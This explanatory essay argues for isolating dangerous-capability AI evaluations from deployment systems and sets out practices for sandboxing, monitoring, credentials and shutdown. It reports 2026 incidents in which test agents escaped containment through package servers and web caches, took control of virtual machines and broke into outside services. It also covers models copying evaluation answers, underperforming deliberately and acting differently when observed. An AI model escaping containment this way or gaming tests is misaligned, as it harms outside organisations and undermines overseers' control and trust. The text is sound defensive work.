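It is hard to estimate how often such incidents happen, because organisations mostly don't publish how many of their evaluations passed without one. Incidents occurred in 8% of AISI's runs (10 of 122) and, by Anthropic's first count, in about 0.004% of its runs (6 of 141,006). These rates are not comparable, because all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained it. Neither rate would include an intrusion that both the tester and the target missed. Irregular puts its rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but doesn't give the total.

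## Whether dangerous capability evaluations should be isolated from deployment systems

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the agents in their 2026 incidents did not reach the systems that serve their users. The incidents harmed outside organisations and, in OpenAI's case, its own research machines. The case for isolating evaluations from deployment systems is therefore based more on what could happen than on recorded harm.

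### The case for isolation

The model under test is often unreleased, with some of its safeguards turned off. In its July tests, OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. An agent in a hacking test looks for gaps in its containment because its task is to find weaknesses, whereas a virus escapes only if it happens to reach a crack in a pipe.

An escape would be worse in a deployment system because it holds users' conversations, payment details and the credentials that control the service. An agent could harm users even if its goal had nothing to do with them. For example, it might find a database password while searching for the answer to its task, and delete records while testing the password.

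A fault in a shared system could also interrupt the service without any break-in. If the engineers who maintain OpenAI's public service had relied on the package server that OpenAI's agents overloaded in July, they might have been unable to install an urgent repair. Sharing a monitoring system would be worse, because one failure would hide problems in both the evaluations and the public service.

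Shared services are also hard to secure. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut many of the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company then had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. A developer could easily let research and deployment share these three services, because both need them.

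It is unclear how reassuring the lack of damage so far should be. OpenAI's agents may have stayed out of deployment systems because the separation held, or because they were looking for answers to hacking tasks and had no reason to search users' accounts. A developer that ran evaluations and deployment systems on one network would provide a better test, but none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed involved such an arrangement. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the damage appears to have been limited even outside the companies.

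Events that are rare per run can still happen often if a developer runs enough tests. In Anthropic's first count, there were 6 break-ins in 141,006 runs. At that rate, a million runs a year would produce about 43. If one in a hundred break-ins could continue into a deployment system on the same network, the developer should expect that to happen roughly once every two years. This calculation is only an illustration, because the one in a hundred is a guess and the 6 break-ins came from tests that were online by mistake.

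### How far the supporters go

In October 2026 an open letter called on organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to "initially default to air gapping" them. Its 463 signatories, from 34 countries, included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) counted 499 by 19 October.

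People use the term *air gap* in two senses. dpa-AFX describes it as physical or logical isolation from outside networks, which could include a firewall. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) describes a true air gap as dedicated equipment with no physical connection to the internet or to other computer systems. Only the second kind of isolation necessarily separates an evaluation from deployment systems, because under the first definition a test machine with no internet connection may still share a login system with the public service.

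The letter is less absolute than its headline demand. It proposes an international body to set standards for safely giving models more access. InfoCom reports that the letter says the permissions of models that stay connected should reflect how hard their behaviour is to predict. The demand can't apply literally to every model in service, because a model with no connection can't answer users over the internet. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* presents the demand as one about testing.

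The signatories' letter called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, a report by the technology site Lowyat.NET. If ordinary precautions would have prevented those incidents, they don't show that an air gap is necessary. The Hugging Face break-in supports the demand better, because the agents got out through a flaw OpenAI did not know about.

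Some security specialists go further than the letter. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that air-gapping was no longer really optional, because agents would look for a way from one layer to the next. Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said developers should definitely consider it. Both work for companies that sell security services, and neither compared air-gapped tests with other well-protected ones.

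OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and Anthropic has ended live web access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. But OpenAI says complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

### Whether an isolated test is realistic

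AISI had connected its agents to the internet for realism. Without a human attacker's usual tools, a model may score below its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show what a model can do but can't establish the limit of its ability. In their example, the older model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming flaw. When Google's Project Naptime gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its first attempt.

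That improvement did not depend on the internet. Naptime gave the model a debugger, a tool for reading code and a place to run programs, all of which can work inside a sandbox. For tasks that involve looking things up, testers can supply a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI now does in training. Tests that involve emailing people or using stolen passwords need simulated people and services, because stored pages can't respond.

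An open internet connection can also make a score too high. OpenAI's agents went online to look for the answers to their tasks, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, copied evaluation answers from GitHub, according to InfoCom. A developer that doesn't notice the copying will credit the model with hacking skill for answers it found online.

How much a low score matters depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards if a model solves 50 of 100 tasks. If the model solves 60 offline, internet access can't change the decision, so there is no reason to risk testing online. If it solves 45, access might raise the score to 50, and the developer could run a few closely supervised tests online. The Naptime result shows that even a very low score may be far below what the model can do, so testers should try better offline tools before they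 conclude anything from a low score.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. Both humans and models found tests easier to spot when an agent was using tools.

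Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when they believed they were being evaluated. A missing internet connection might help a model recognise a test, as might invented company names and unusually tidy tasks.

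When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect depends on what the test measures. In a test of ability, the result is distorted if the model deliberately does badly, which Barnett and Thiergart warn could lead a developer to choose inadequate safeguards. In a test of behaviour, the result is misleading even if the model only behaves well because it is being observed.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation. A tester who connects a model to the internet for realism therefore can't assume that the model will treat it as real, and a model that doesn't may harm people outside the test.

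Developers can make a test more convincing without a live connection by building it from records of real use. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes taking past user conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model write the next reply. The models treated these conversations as tests less often than they did artificial ones. The method works best for conversation. If the original user had asked an agent to book a flight, the testers would have to simulate the airline's website, and the model might then recognize the test. The method also brings user data into the research environment, so the developer has to protect the copied conversations there.

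### Judging safeguards together with the service

Evaluators can't always judge a safeguard apart from the service around it. A public AI service may combine the model's own refusals with filters, usage limits and staff who close suspicious accounts. An isolated test of the model leaves out most of these. It may show that a user can trick the model into writing an attack program, but not that a filter would have blocked the program or that staff would have closed the account within an hour.

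The usual solution is to build a faithful copy of the service inside the isolated environment. This works for filters and instructions, which are software and can run anywhere. But the copy can become outdated as the live service changes, and it has no real users. A filter that catches every attack in the copy might perform worse in the live service, where its owner may have to make it less sensitive to avoid blocking some of the millions of harmless requests.

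Some evaluations have to be run on the live service. For instance, only a live test can show whether the night staff notice when one person spreads an attack over twenty accounts. The developer could create the accounts itself, aim the attack at a machine it owns, cap the number of requests and tell one senior member of the night staff about the test.

A dangerous capability evaluation run on the live service should use the released model with its normal safeguards on. This adds little danger because any customer could already make the same requests. A version with its safeguards off should not run there, because a permissions error could give a customer access to it. The experiment could then harm people outside the lab through an ordinary user account, without the model escaping.

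### Protections that isolation can remove

The most awkward evidence for supporters of isolation comes from OpenAI's investigation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside the limits of its hacking tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the company's production harness and instructions. The baseline used the simpler instructions that OpenAI gives research models. OpenAI says in one passage that the production harness is from Codex, its programming agent, and in another that it is from ChatGPT.

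OpenAI also tried its production reviewer on records of the incident. The reviewer is a second model that checks any action needing extra permissions before the action takes effect, and then blocks it or asks the user. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

These results suggest that the research setting lacked protections that customers had. But OpenAI gives only a relative figure. If, for example, the model attacked outside infrastructure in 40% of baseline runs, the rate with production instructions would be under 0.4%, which could still mean almost 40 attacks in 10,000 runs. The reviewer would have missed some actions, and one missed action might be enough for a break-in. The reviewer also can't ask for permission when an evaluation runs overnight with no user, so the harness would have to treat every flag as a refusal.

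The experiment compared two harnesses, not two networks, so it gives no reason to run evaluations on deployment systems. A developer can copy the harness, the instructions and the reviewer into an isolated environment, and need only omit safeguards that would defeat the test's purpose, such as filters that stop hacking requests from reaching the model. Instructions to stay within limits might also lower the measured ability, which the developer could check by running a sample of tasks with and without them.

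The copied protections should supplement the sandbox. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Production instructions are a prompt too, and an agent under pressure to finish a task may not follow them.

Isolated systems can also get less monitoring, so their failures may go unnoticed. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning more on internal programming work than on research. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though this is a judgement in hindsight. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, but their ability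 to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

### Cost, delay and outside evaluators

Strong isolation takes time even for a well-supported organisation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute took about two months to resume most evaluation activity after its July incident, even though several of its teams and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worked on the changes. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to look for holes in the company's new restrictions. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million. A five-person evaluator could not afford that, and might have only a few weeks with the model.

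If small evaluators drop out, developers lose some of the people best placed to question their results. But weak security at an evaluator is also dangerous. A 2026 report from RUSI, a British security research institute, found that the risks of giving outsiders access to advanced models were poorly mapped and lacked adequate standards, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says the customer depends on infrastructure that it often can't inspect. If the evaluator discovers a wrong setting three months later, it may be unable to tell the customer which runs were affected.

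Small evaluators could work inside an isolated facility run by someone else. A developer's own facility would be convenient, but the developer could see the test questions and would control the records that the evaluator needs to check its work. A government facility avoids part of this conflict of interest. World Wide Technology, an American firm, already offers a commercial facility, which its vice president Chris Konrad recommended to Alspach as the safe place the industry needs. A fault in any shared facility can affect all its users at once, as happened when one of Irregular's test environments was online for several customers.

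Developers could also pay for the isolation their tests require, since they decide how dangerous a model to give evaluators. An evaluator that only asks the model written questions needs much less protection, which is a reason not to apply one standard to every test.

### Sorting evaluations by what the model can touch

It is safer to decide how much to isolate an evaluation by what the model can reach than by the test's subject. A written question about nerve gas gives the model nothing to act on, whereas Anthropic's false police tip came from an automated test that apparently had nothing to do with hacking.

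| What the model can touch | Boundary that matters most | Separation from deployment systems |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions only | Other evaluations and training data | Shared data centres are acceptable, but users must not be able to reach a version with safeguards off |
| Tools and invented targets | Research environment and public internet | No shared machines, credentials or package servers |
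| Tools and internet access | Outside organisations | As above, and the developer also blocks the agent from its own public services |
| People or laboratory materials | The laboratory, its staff and the people taking part | Separate accounts for participants; network isolation does little about the physical hazard |

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre, belongs in the first row. The company tested roughly 30 models on it, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models also answered most questions they had identified as possibly harmful. The question set is the main thing to protect, because a model trained on the answers will get a meaningless score.

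In the second row, nobody means to use the public internet, but it still matters because Irregular's invented company name caused harm only through an open connection. In the third row, the connection is deliberate, so the testers have to limit which sites the agent can use and what it may do there. The developer's own service is also on the internet, so an agent could attack it from outside as any other attacker could.

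The last row is necessary because written tests don't show whether people can carry out the work. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus when they used an AI model as well as the internet. If 20% had succeeded without the model, about 54% would have succeeded with it. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of practical steps. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. A laboratory trial needs biological containment and checks on who takes part, and disconnecting the computer would not provide either.

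A small change can move an evaluation from one row to another. If a tester gives a model live web search to help with written questions, the test moves from the first row to the third. The developer should therefore review the classification whenever anyone adds a tool, credential or connection, not only when the questions change.

### Models used inside the company

A developer may use an unreleased model internally for months, which blurs the distinction made so far between models under test and models in service. If the model helps engineers write code for the public service, it works with that service's code and perhaps its credentials. It is then part of a production operation, even though no customer has used it.

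If the model already has internal access, isolating the evaluation protects the service from one copy of the model while another copy works inside it. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the model before giving it internal access and by limiting that access until the results are in. But this order is hard to maintain, because developers often want to use a model while they are still training it. The September escape that led OpenAI to pause its training happened during training, not during an evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that a dangerous model could do serious harm in training or internal use, before any test of the finished version.

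AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For isolation, a model's permissions matter more than its release date. If an internal programming agent can change the public service, the developer should treat it as already deployed and keep it separate from versions of the same model that run with safeguards off.

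### What rules and commitments require

Neither EU rules nor US federal law specifically requires developers to run evaluations on systems separate from those that serve users. They mostly set broader duties or leave the matter to voluntary guidance.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, testers should match the tools and skill of a realistic attacker, which favours a more open test, but developers should also protect unreleased models from theft, including by the models themselves, which favours a more closed one. The code calls for appropriate access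 for outside evaluators but leaves much of what that means in practice undefined, and it does not prescribe a network layout.

NDTV notes that no US federal law specifically governs these models. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The White House accord that six companies signed in September has no formal enforcement mechanism.

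The most detailed US guidance is a set of ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October 2026. Under these practices, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes, and should start a training run or evaluation only when senior leaders accept the risk. Agents should have no more access than their task requires, and any network access should go only to listed destinations through a monitored gateway. The network rule is weaker than the open letter's default because it allows a connection. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices apply particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

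Australia may go further. On 10 November its government announced plans for mandatory security controls at every stage of development and deployment, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, with a regulator to enforce them. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement included no draft law or starting date. The guidance that Australia's cyber agency published two days later covers test environments for agents with tools, credentials or network access, but not the production environments where agents work. In Britain, AISI wants to develop best practice with the industry and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

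## Setting up and running an isolated AI evaluation

A developer that isolates a dangerous capability evaluation has to set up accounts, machines, network rules and staff rotas for it. Most of the advice on doing this is new and voluntary, though AISI says best practice could later inform formal standards.

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests of hacking ability. It also applies where testers have reduced a model's safeguards. It uses "harness" in a wider sense, to mean all the controls, monitoring and infrastructure around the agent.

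### Stating what the model could misuse

The first key action in the Australian guidance is threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Staff can list everything the agent will have access to and write down the worst use of each item, whom it would harm and what would prevent it. For example, a tool that installs software might also let the agent leave messages on a shared server. If nothing would prevent the worst use, staff remove the item or add a barrier.

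The list should cover more than hacking. National Law Review reports that the US agencies' October 2026 practices give examples of incidents that include contacting outsiders, making payments and moving machinery without authorisation. The US definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker causes by planting instructions for the agent to read, but the developer should plan for these too because they could do just as much damage.

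Staff should also consider what the agent could learn about them. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent could use such details to guess passwords or write a convincing message to an employee. Staff should remove names, old logs and notes from the machines before the test.

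### Separate accounts, hardware or sites

The cheapest way to separate an evaluation from deployment systems is to run it in its own cloud account. The evaluation then has its own permissions, but it may still share physical machines with other work, and an administrator login that works for both accounts connects them.

Separate hardware costs more, but it helps if an agent escapes its sandbox onto the host machine, because no other work is running there. A separate site also needs its own network lines and staff. Distance alone does not stop an agent, so a separate site is worth paying for mainly when the evaluation includes laboratory work or outside evaluators need to control the building.

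Separate hardware in a separate account with its own login system is a sensible choice for a hacking test with safeguards off. A test made up of written questions usually needs only the separate account.

The model normally runs outside the sandbox, on specialised processors, and the harness passes text between the model and the sandbox. This link has to stay open, so it should carry only commands and their output, and the harness should start every exchange. The Vanguard USA reports that the US practices call for particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model without monitoring. The sandbox should therefore have no route to the machines that store the weights.

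### Confining the code

Developers often run each test in a *container*, which keeps programs apart but lets them share the host machine's operating system. A flaw in that system can expose everything on the host. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. It takes longer to start and uses more memory, but it leaves an agent fewer ways to reach the host. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

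The US practices also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Staff create a new machine for each run, copy the records when the run ends and then destroy the machine, so that the next agent can't use files or keys the last one left behind.

A virtual machine alone isn't enough to isolate an agent. In July 2026 an agent at OpenAI gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The company's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but it then got out through the package server. The network therefore needs its own restrictions that still work when the agent controls the virtual machine.

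### Closing the network twice

Staff should block all outbound access except to destinations on a written list. The list can be empty for most tests with invented targets. OpenAI now restricts network access around both the sandbox and the cluster of machines that runs it. It is also adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits.

The second level helps only if it is independent of the first. If one settings file controls both, a single typing error can open both. It is safer if different people maintain the two lists, use different software, and cannot change each other's list.

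Some tests need internet access, but AISI now requires staff to justify it instead of allowing it by default. A useful justification lists the sites, the runs that need them and the result that would change without them. "More realistic" is too vague, because it would justify a connection for almost any test.

Anthropic has ended live web access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. That change alone would not have prevented the incidents the company disclosed in July, because it already believed those test machines were offline. Staff also need to check every connection before a run.

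### Replacing shared services with offline copies

Agents need software packages and documentation, but a live server that supplies them can become a way out of the isolated environment. Staff can instead download a fixed set once, check it, and put a read-only copy inside each run's environment. The agent can then install what it needs without a shared server that could hold messages for other agents or forward its requests to the internet.

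A fixed copy will lack some things an attacker would have. Staff can record each request for a missing item and add the useful items between batches of runs.

As a compromise, OpenAI blocks high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, but lets them use a service that supplies cached web pages when a particular task needs them. Other research work may also fetch live pages through the service, with case-by-case approval.

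A cache is a safe substitute for the internet only if it returns nothing but pages it already holds. If it fetches a missing page, the request can carry data to an outside machine. In May, agents in one OpenAI workload used an earlier web cache to write to Hugging Face.

Staff need to read the logs during the run, so the logs have to leave the environment. They can leave through a one-way link, which gives the agent no return path. If the developer uses an ordinary logging server instead, it should dedicate that server to the evaluation and treat it as part of the containment.

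### Credentials for each run

Each run should have its own login that gives access only to what the run needs and expires when the run ends. Staff can then tell from the logs which run did what, and can cancel one login without interrupting other runs. The Australian guidance likewise recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

An agent's login should expire when its run ends. If a six-hour run has a login that lasts a day, another agent that finds it may have 18 hours to use it after the run is over. Some of the access tokens that agents obtained at OpenAI in July were valid for a year. If a run needs more time, the harness should renew the login from outside the sandbox, so that the agent can't extend its own access.

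### Targets that belong to nobody

A test designer who invents a company also has to invent its web address, which somebody may already own. Internet standards reserve endings such as .test and .example, so nobody can register a real website under them. If a network barrier fails, an attack on an address with one of these endings has no real site to reach.

However, a model may recognise the domain ending and behave as if nothing it does is real. A developer that wants a more convincing name can register an ordinary domain and keep it for as long as the test is in use. Developers should take the same care with email addresses and telephone numbers, since an agent may try to contact the people it reads about.

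### Tasks that can be solved

Before the evaluation, staff should run a known solution to every task in the environment the agent will use. This finds missing files, wrong passwords and programs that no longer start. A solution that worked last year on a connected machine may fail on an offline one.

AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. Having an intended route that works matters because some of its agents wrongly concluded that they had to go outside the limits to finish. A very hard task can stay in the test as long as it has a legitimate solution.

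Sometimes nobody knows whether a task has a solution, for example when it tests whether a model can discover a new flaw. Staff should run such tasks separately under closer supervision. In every task, the agent should be able to report that it can't continue, and the harness should then end the run. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had no such option when it tried to abandon its exercise.

The instructions should specify what the agent may attack and how it may use everything else. AISI's instructions in July left out the second point. Clearer instructions take almost no effort to write and may prevent some incidents, but the containment should still work if the agent ignores them.

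### Watching while the test runs

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in an NCSC statement after the summer's incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough. AISI has since introduced monitoring designed to watch each evaluation as it runs and flag or block actions outside its limits.

In a hacking test, the monitor should flag actions outside the written limits. Flagging all hacking would be of little use, because nearly every run would trigger an alert. The monitor should flag any attempt to contact an unlisted address, however harmless it looks, but not an attack on the invented company, which is part of the task.

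OpenAI is extending a second kind of monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. The company aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it may omit something important, so staff still need independent records from the network and the machines.

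Staff can also plant decoys, such as a false password where no legitimate task would lead an agent, and any use of it raises an alarm. OpenAI is adding such decoys, and the US practices recommend them. Well-placed decoys produce few false alarms, but they detect only an agent that finds and uses one.

### OpenAI's response rule

OpenAI also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as one for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever responds can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

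The new rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under it, OpenAI's staff could not have let the 27 June evaluation continue just because they had traced the alert to its source, since the scanning had really happened.

Staff could still avoid a pause by arguing that such an alert is false because scanning is normal in a hacking test. The developer should therefore define a false alert in advance. A reasonable definition is an alert about activity that didn't happen or that the written limits allowed.

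If both periods run to their full length, an agent can continue for an hour after the monitor flags its activity. The intrusion at Hugging Face took much longer, but outside systems had installed the malicious package from Anthropic's test within about an hour. After a clear breach of the outer boundary, it would be safer to pause the run automatically and then investigate, because a needless pause usually wastes only some computing time.

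The rule also depends on someone responding to alerts. OpenAI says it is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Until such a system works, a developer could run its riskiest tests only when staff are at their desks.

### Rehearsing the shutdown

The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and ensuring that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. The developer first has to decide what stopping a test involves. For an agent on a network, a sensible order is to cut the connections, freeze the machines, cancel the credentials and stop the model from issuing commands. Freezing a machine preserves evidence that deleting it would destroy. The US practices call for keeping the model's weights and the test environment to the extent needed for an investigation.

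A rehearsal should include a night shift, a person who didn't build the system, and a failed monitor. If staff can't see what an agent is doing, they have no basis for letting it continue. The Vanguard USA reports that the US practices call for a shutdown policy covering monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

It can be hard to find every copy of a running test. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. When AISI's staff ended their runs in July, they also disabled internal access to the institute's most capable models.

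Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already sent out. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users they had contacted. The shutdown plan should therefore include contact details for any outside service an agent could reach and the name of the person who will call.

### Recording the configuration

For every run, the harness should record the model version, instructions, tools, software copy, network lists, credentials and any safeguards that staff switched off. It should store this record where the agent can't change it. If someone later finds a wrong setting, they can use the record to identify the runs it affected.

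When a contractor runs the test, both organisations need the same record of what they agreed. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It also said it would set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, and clearer rules for reporting incidents. The agreement should name the person who checks that the machines are offline, because Anthropic and Irregular had each misunderstood the arrangement.

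### Resuming after an alert

Under the US practices, operators should confirm before restarting an agent that the monitors, logs, network lists and shutdown mechanisms all work. But a barrier can work as designed and still have the flaw that caused the alert, so the developer should also explain how the agent got past the limits or remove the route it used. When OpenAI restarted in July, blocking the known routes was not enough.

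In August AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessing how it designed them. On 1 October it reported that it had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation activity. It described this as the first phase of the work. Because AISI had published its commitments beforehand, outsiders could compare them with what it later reported, although AISI itself judged whether it had met them.

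OpenAI's condition for ending its September training pause was looser. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The statement doesn't specify which safeguards it needed or how anyone would test them. But in its plan after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promises to settle who may pause an activity and who may approve restoring it.

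### A worked evaluation

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. The developer will add them if the model solves at least 250 of 500 hacking tasks with its refusals reduced and its filters off. Each task is a small invented network with a known weakness. The model gets four attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

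The evaluation consists of 2,000 runs of up to six hours each. With 100 runs at a time, it needs 20 batches, or up to 120 hours. The developer runs two batches a day while staff are present, so the evaluation should take ten days. Running batches overnight as well would halve that, but would require night staff to watch them.

| Decision | Setting |
|---|---|
| What the agent may reach | Its own virtual machine, the invented network for its task, and a read-only copy of software and documentation |
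| What it may not reach | The internet, other runs, the rest of the research environment and all deployment systems |
| Where it runs | Separate hardware and accounts, with a new virtual machine and a six-hour login for each run |
| Who watches | A security engineer and someone who knows the tasks, neither of whom has a bonus that depends on the schedule |
| What pauses one run | A blocked attempt to reach an unlisted address, or use of a decoy password inside the run's own machine |
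| What pauses every run | Any successful outside connection, contact between runs, a monitor that fails for two minutes, or an alert that staff can't explain within 30 minutes |
| Who approves a restart | The head of security and the senior manager who approved the evaluation |

Before starting the evaluation, staff test the known solution to each task. The solutions work for 460 tasks. Another 28 fail because the offline copy lacks a package, so staff add the packages and try again. The last 12 can't be solved, and staff replace them with spare tasks that pass.

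They then rehearse the shutdown. Freezing all the machines takes four minutes, but the harness treats the frozen runs as crashes and restarts them, because the programmers had added automatic restart to save time. They change the harness so that only the two approving managers can restart a run after a shutdown.

If the monitor flags 1% of the runs, staff will have 20 alerts to examine, or about two a day. Pausing every run for half an hour after each alert would add 10 hours to the evaluation. If the monitor flagged 10%, the pauses would add 100 hours and nearly double the evaluation's length. Most alerts therefore pause only the run that caused them.

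On the third afternoon, the monitor flags an agent reading a file that its task didn't supply. Staff can't explain the file within 30 minutes, so they pause everything. Two hours later, they find that a storage setting has let runs in the same batch write to a shared folder. The configuration record shows that somebody changed the setting that morning, so both of the day's batches are affected. Staff remove the folder, confirm that the controls work and get approval to restart. They discard and repeat the 200 affected runs, which adds about a day.

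In the end, the model solves 231 tasks, which is below the threshold. But in 34 of the tasks it failed, it had requested a tool or page missing from the offline copy. Solving all of these would have raised the total to 265, so the lack of internet access could have changed the decision. Staff add the missing items and rerun the 34 tasks offline. The model solves 21 of them, which brings the total to 252, so the developer adds the stronger safeguards.

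If the first score had been 190, solving all 34 tasks would have raised it only to 224. The upper limit could be higher, because a model may not request a page when its context shows that it is offline. The developer could check this by giving the agent more tools and stored pages for a sample of the tasks it failed without requesting anything.

The evaluation also loses some realism that better tools can't restore. The invented networks have no employees to deceive and no security team that changes its defences during an attack. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do against people. To test that, the developer would need to add simulated employees and defenders inside the same boundary, then return to the first step and work out what the model could do with them.

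## Checking that the separation holds

In the hypothetical AI evaluation, one changed setting let runs share a folder, and the monitor detected it the same afternoon. Separation can also weaken over years through small decisions that seem reasonable to the people making them and trigger no alarm.

### Why separation weakens

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) gave an influential explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictured work as moving within three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation can't cover its costs; beyond the second, staff can't keep up; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, so the work moves away from the first two limits and towards the third.

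Having several barriers can hide this movement, because nobody notices when one fails and the others hold. The danger of a shortcut then depends on shortcuts that people in other departments have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes too many passengers, overloaded lorries, equipment added at the shipyard and pressure on the crew to save time. Different people were responsible for each, and none of them could easily see how the risks added up. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in simulations, though its model is built from Rasmussen's own assumptions.

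Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people tend to use them up. He thought safety campaigns work only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise near it, which regular tests and drills can do.

Work can also openly exceed its original limit. In *System Effects*, Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the official Columbia investigation, compared the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had damaged the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights before it destroyed Challenger. Pieces of foam had also struck shuttles before one fatally damaged Columbia. NASA, the US space agency, had known about both problems for years.

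Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, studied it and judged the shuttle safe to fly. They thought they had fixed the problem when the next flight had less damage, and dismissed it as a freak event when a flight had much more. Damage that appeared often enough came to look like normal operation. Each judgement became the starting point for the next, so NASA could accept more and more damage without anyone deciding to raise the limit.

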